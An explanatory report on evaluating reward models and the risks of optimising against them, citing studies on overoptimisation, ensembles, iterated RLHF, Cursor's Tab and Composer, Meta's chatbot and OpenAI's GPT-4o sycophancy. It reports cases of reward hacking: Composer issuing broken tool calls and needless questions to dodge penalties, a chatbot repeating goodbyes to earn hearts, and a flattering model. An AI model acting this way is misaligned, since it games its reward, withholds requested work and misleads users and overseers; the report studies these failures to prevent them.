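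Baselines only catch shortcuts that somebody has thought of. *TASTE* found several others in AI judges. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared one, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct judgments. When Baig and colleagues supplied examples of the researchers' preferences, models often used crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A reward model trained on four specialists could easily learn similar rules.

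A developer can look for such habits by changing one thing at a time and rescoring the text. For example, the developer can reword the request, add a paragraph that repeats what the report already says, or replace "a year" with "p.a.", the form one specialist uses. None of these changes should raise the score by much. If the specialists gave reasons for some choices, the developer can also check whether the model's preference depends on the differences they named, as *RightDiff* does with annotators' explanations.

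### Calibration and fresh comparisons

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often experts choose each text. Among pairs where it gives one text an 80% chance of being chosen, experts should choose that text about 80% of the time. To check this, a developer sorts the test pairs into a few groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average probability with how often the experts chose the text in question. With 100 pairs, the developer can use about four or five groups at most.

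Reward models trained on edits tend to be overconfident. The final text wins every training pair, so the data don't indicate which choices were close. Suppose that, in one group of pairs, the model scores one text three points above the other, which implies a 95% chance of winning, but specialists choose that text only 80% of the time. An 80% chance corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, so dividing all scores by about 2.2 would correct this group. If the other groups need a similar divisor, one divisor is enough to calibrate the model. The division doesn't change which text ranks first, but it matters if the office uses the lead to decide when a specialist should see both drafts.

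Pairing drafts with their edited versions can't measure how accurately the reward model compares drafts, because the edited version would win every test pair, as in training. The office needs new comparisons between two unedited drafts from its current policy, where either draft can win. It should choose the requests at random from recent work, show the drafts in random order and hide the reward model's scores from reviewers.

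At least two specialists should judge each pair independently. How often they agree sets the ceiling on the accuracy that can be measured for these pairs, which the office would otherwise have to estimate from studies of other people's work. The specialists can also record how sure they are and may answer that they have no preference, because forcing a choice between two equally good drafts only adds noise. If they discuss their disagreements afterwards, the office should keep both the original and revised answers.

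Reading two 900-word drafts takes about seven and a half minutes, so 100 pairs take each specialist about 12 hours. If a reward model scored 75% on those pairs, the margin of error would be 8 or 9 points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful model from random guessing but too large to choose between two similar models. Having the specialists judge ten of the pairs again a month later adds little more than an hour each and gives a first estimate of how often they contradict themselves.

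## What happens when a system is optimised against the reward model

A reward model that does well on logged drafts can still fail in use, because optimisation changes the drafts it has to judge. Suppose the office's reward model wrongly adds five points to any draft that contains the sentence "All figures have been checked." The current policy writes that sentence in one draft out of 200, so about one test pair in 100 contains it, and the fault lowers measured accuracy by at most one percentage point. In best-of-8 selection, though, 4% of requests will produce at least one draft with the sentence, and that draft will usually be selected. In best-of-64, the share of such requests rises to 27%. Reinforcement learning could lead the policy to write the sentence in every report, whether or not anybody checked the figures.

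*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured such a decline. A fixed model predicted which of a policy's proposals would earn more than their group's average, and the researchers then carried out the proposals to check the predictions. The predictions were right 78% of the time at training step 16, 52% at step 64 and 43% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. Among the proposals that training reinforced, the share that were actually below average rose from 18% to 55%. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on a static predictor, started at 68% and fell only to 62%.

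### How real quality rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model. A larger reward model, instead of people, labelled their comparisons, and the same model supplied the "real" score of each output. Reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, two formulas fitted the results:

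- best-of-n selection: real gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: real gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the rate at which optimisation initially improves quality, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/2β. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Drafts per request | d | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
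| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's own score keeps rising all the way down the table, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Some of the gap between score and quality is due to luck. If outputs vary as much in the reward model's errors as in their quality, only half of an output's lead in score reflects better quality. But if the errors follow a bell curve, luck alone would never make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

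Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its real score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the real score at any given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

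### How much optimisation 220 pairs can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on the real gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, s is the standard deviation of quality among the possible responses, and p is the share of those responses that suit any one prompt. This share is a simplified measure of how well comparisons for one prompt help with another.

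With the office's 220 pairs and p = 1, the value that gives the highest limit, the limit is 3.5 standard deviations. A thousand times as many pairs would raise it to only 5.1. If p is 1%, the limit for 220 pairs drops to 1.8, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 1.7, which corresponds to choosing from about 14 drafts, can't raise it further. Nobody knows the right p for pension reports, but the calculation suggests that picking the best of a few drafts is better than a long run of reinforcement learning.

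The paper tested the formula on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, again using a larger model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57% for M. Log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminished steeply. This pattern persisted when the researchers randomised labels so that a third were wrong. The experiments did not use human preferences or train a policy.

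The office can test whether selecting harder on the reward model's score makes its drafts worse. For 50 recent requests, a specialist could compare a random draft with the highest-scoring of 4 and, separately, with the highest-scoring of 32, without knowing which is which. If the best of 32 beats the random draft clearly less often than the best of 4 does, quality peaked somewhere below 32 drafts. Each win rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so this test can only detect a large fall.

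### Ensembles and pessimism

One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, so that an output can't win by exploiting an error in only one of them. How well this works depends on how similar their errors are. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging leaves this share of the error variance:

1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the share is 68%, so the five are worth about 1.5 independent models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimated about the same value for panels of four real models.

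They also prove that the models' scores can't reveal an error that all of them share. The same high scores could come from accurate models judging a good output or from models that all overrate a bad one. Five reward models trained on the office's edits would probably all give higher scores to outputs that use the specialists' abbreviations, and their agreement would make those scores look reliable.

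Pessimism, a more cautious way to combine the scores, assigns a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026). A developer can use the lowest score in the ensemble or subtract a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement.

Afrin and Shihab compared these rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Picking answers with the best single judge solved 9 problems, and averaging five judges solved 12. The two pessimistic rules, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, each solved 13. These differences are small enough to be chance. Compared with the average single judge, the ensemble of five improved the share solved by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% range of 0.3 to 5.8. It reduced score inflation much more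 clearly, but the pessimistic rules added almost nothing to averaging here.

### Fresh labels

Collecting new labels on the new policy's outputs addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model for each, the final gain increases by βd log k. Two rounds add 0.69βd and four add 1.39βd, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

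Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge, which labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, heavy optimisation drove the real score below zero. After four rounds, the real score stayed positive with every method they compared for combining the labels. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

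Training each reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest labels. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the safest choice, because a policy that had overoptimised once often failed to recover. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest of their scores helped more when the reward models were larger, but still did no better than pooling the labels. Of the remedies in these experiments, fresh labels have the strongest support.

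Retraining the reward model can also reinforce its errors. The policy produces the outputs that people label, so it influences what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that a policy trained only to maximise the current reward model's score can produce data that reinforces the errors it exploits. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. This matters for the office because learning only a small correction to a general reward model, though sensible with 220 pairs, also limits what the model can represent.

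Their remedy adjusts each output's score based on how the last retraining changed it. If retraining lowered the score of a certain kind of output, the reward model was probably overrating it and may still be, so the method lowers the score further. In a test with a policy of about 1 billion parameters, a language model judge preferred the adjusted policy's answers 242 times and the standard policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated judge's true preferences won more clearly, by 440 to 256, but a real developer wouldn't have those preferences for every candidate.

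### How Cursor trains on acceptance

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the best-documented case of optimisation on live user decisions. It trains its policies on user signals without first fitting a reward model to predict them. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

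0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Rewards of 0.4 for acceptance and −0.6 for rejection would raise the threshold to 60%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

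The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of programming, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the benefit seems to have come from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This helps them concentrate, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that the model writes better code.

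The training method needs decisions about the current policy's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. When the article appeared, this took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The office can't use this method because its whole log contains just 1,000 decisions. A separate reward model lets it reuse old decisions but introduces the errors described above.

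### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. This training supplements an earlier stage of large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, with extra rewards for good communication and coding style, which Cursor describes in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

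Training on live signals also produced two failures. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt averages −0.6, while a broken call gets no label and is left out of training. Training therefore repeatedly lowers the probability of genuine attempts at such tasks, but never that of broken calls. The mistake was treating missing labels as harmless when the policy's outputs could determine which labels were missing. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

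The office's log has the same gap, because its automatic check withheld 50 drafts that cited no source and no specialist reviewed them. A reward model trained only on reviewed drafts has no example of this fault, and a policy trained against it could start to omit sources. The office should add those drafts to the training data as rejections.

In its second failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making difficult edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Some of the questions were probably useful, since a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not distinguish these from unnecessary ones. Cursor noticed a steep decline in the rate of edits and changed the reward.

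Tab also earns 0 for doing nothing, but in its case this is deliberate, because nobody has asked it for a suggestion and silence is often right. The office's policy is more like Composer, which has been asked for work. If a draft that says "please confirm the retirement date" never counts against the policy, training will favour such requests even when the date is in the source file. Reviewers could mark each request for information as necessary or unnecessary with one click.

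### Approval without better work

Closing such gaps and collecting fresh labels can make a reward model better at predicting approval, but neither helps when people approve of the wrong things. The simulated experiments can't test for this problem because the simulated judge's opinion defines quality.

Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on a million logged messages to predict these reactions. The reward model's average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love Reactions when real users tried each version. None of the ten had been trained against this reward model.

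Next, they trained policies against it, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety:

| Weight on Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

As the reward model predicted, people reacted more often. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and logged messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues recommend checking this reward model's score before releasing a new version, but only together with tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

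OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The evidence doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, although OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

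A specialist is less likely than a chatbot user to reward a cheerful goodbye, but the office's policy could learn subtler habits, such as a confident tone, a tidy layout or vague sentences that contain nothing to correct.

### How the policy changes the next log

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as one in which later training data depend on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions. For instance, a bank that lends only to applicants its model favours will later have repayment records only for them. The office would create such a loop if it let high-scoring drafts skip review. Its log would then contain no judgements of the highest-scoring drafts, the ones most likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

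Reviewers' attention creates another loop, even if they still open every draft. An invented example compares 1,000 drafts before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 100 | 60 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 20% |
| Bad drafts caught | 60 | 12 |
| Bad drafts sent to clients | 40 | 48 |

The policy has improved. But because the drafts look better and faults are rarer, reviewers read less carefully, and more bad reports reach clients. Judging by the log, the number of bad drafts has fallen by 80%, but the actual fall is 40%. The next reward model will learn from 12 caught faults instead of 60, and from 48 bad drafts labelled as approved. Those 48 will mostly contain the faults that reviewers find hardest to see, so the next round of training will encourage those faults.

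Fresh labels from routine review therefore don't offer the protection that fresh labels gave in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where the simulated judge was equally careful in every round. To get similar protection, the office needs to carefully re-review a random sample of new drafts as well as the highest-scoring ones.

### When real users expose the problem

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be noticed when a model is trained on live interactions with users. In a simulation, a policy that exploits the reward just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt at cheating "essentially becomes a bug report". Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model.

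That condition is the weak point, because flattery doesn't obstruct a programmer's work as broken tool calls and endless questions do, so users have less reason to complain about it. Users in OpenAI's small live test seemed to like the new GPT-4o, and the company released it partly for that reason, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days of starting the release. Wider use exposed the problem, but the approval data from the test had favoured releasing the update.

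Cursor's argument holds for a small expert panel when the failure is visible in the draft and makes the reviewer's job harder. Specialists will notice missing sections or needless questions, perhaps sooner than a crowd would, since four colleagues who read similar reports can compare notes. The argument fails for a wrong charge in a file the reviewer didn't open, and for any failure that makes approval easier. Specialists may also delete the same empty sentence from every draft without reporting it, although anyone who checks the logged edits will see the pattern.

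Low volume also makes bad habits harder to detect. Cursor discovered Composer's avoidance of edits by monitoring a rate across a huge volume of use. Suppose the office writes about 80 drafts a month and a bad habit spreads from 0.7% of them to 2.8%, as "bye" did. The habit would go from appearing in about one draft every two months to about two a month, and nobody would recognise that as a trend without knowing what to count.

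The office can make up for this by asking its specialists directly. Before each new policy or reward model goes into use, two of them could read 20 of its highest-scoring drafts next to 20 from the previous version and describe any difference in their own words. If they object, the office should delay the release even if the approval rate has risen. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI made a similar commitment to block releases based on such qualitative warnings.
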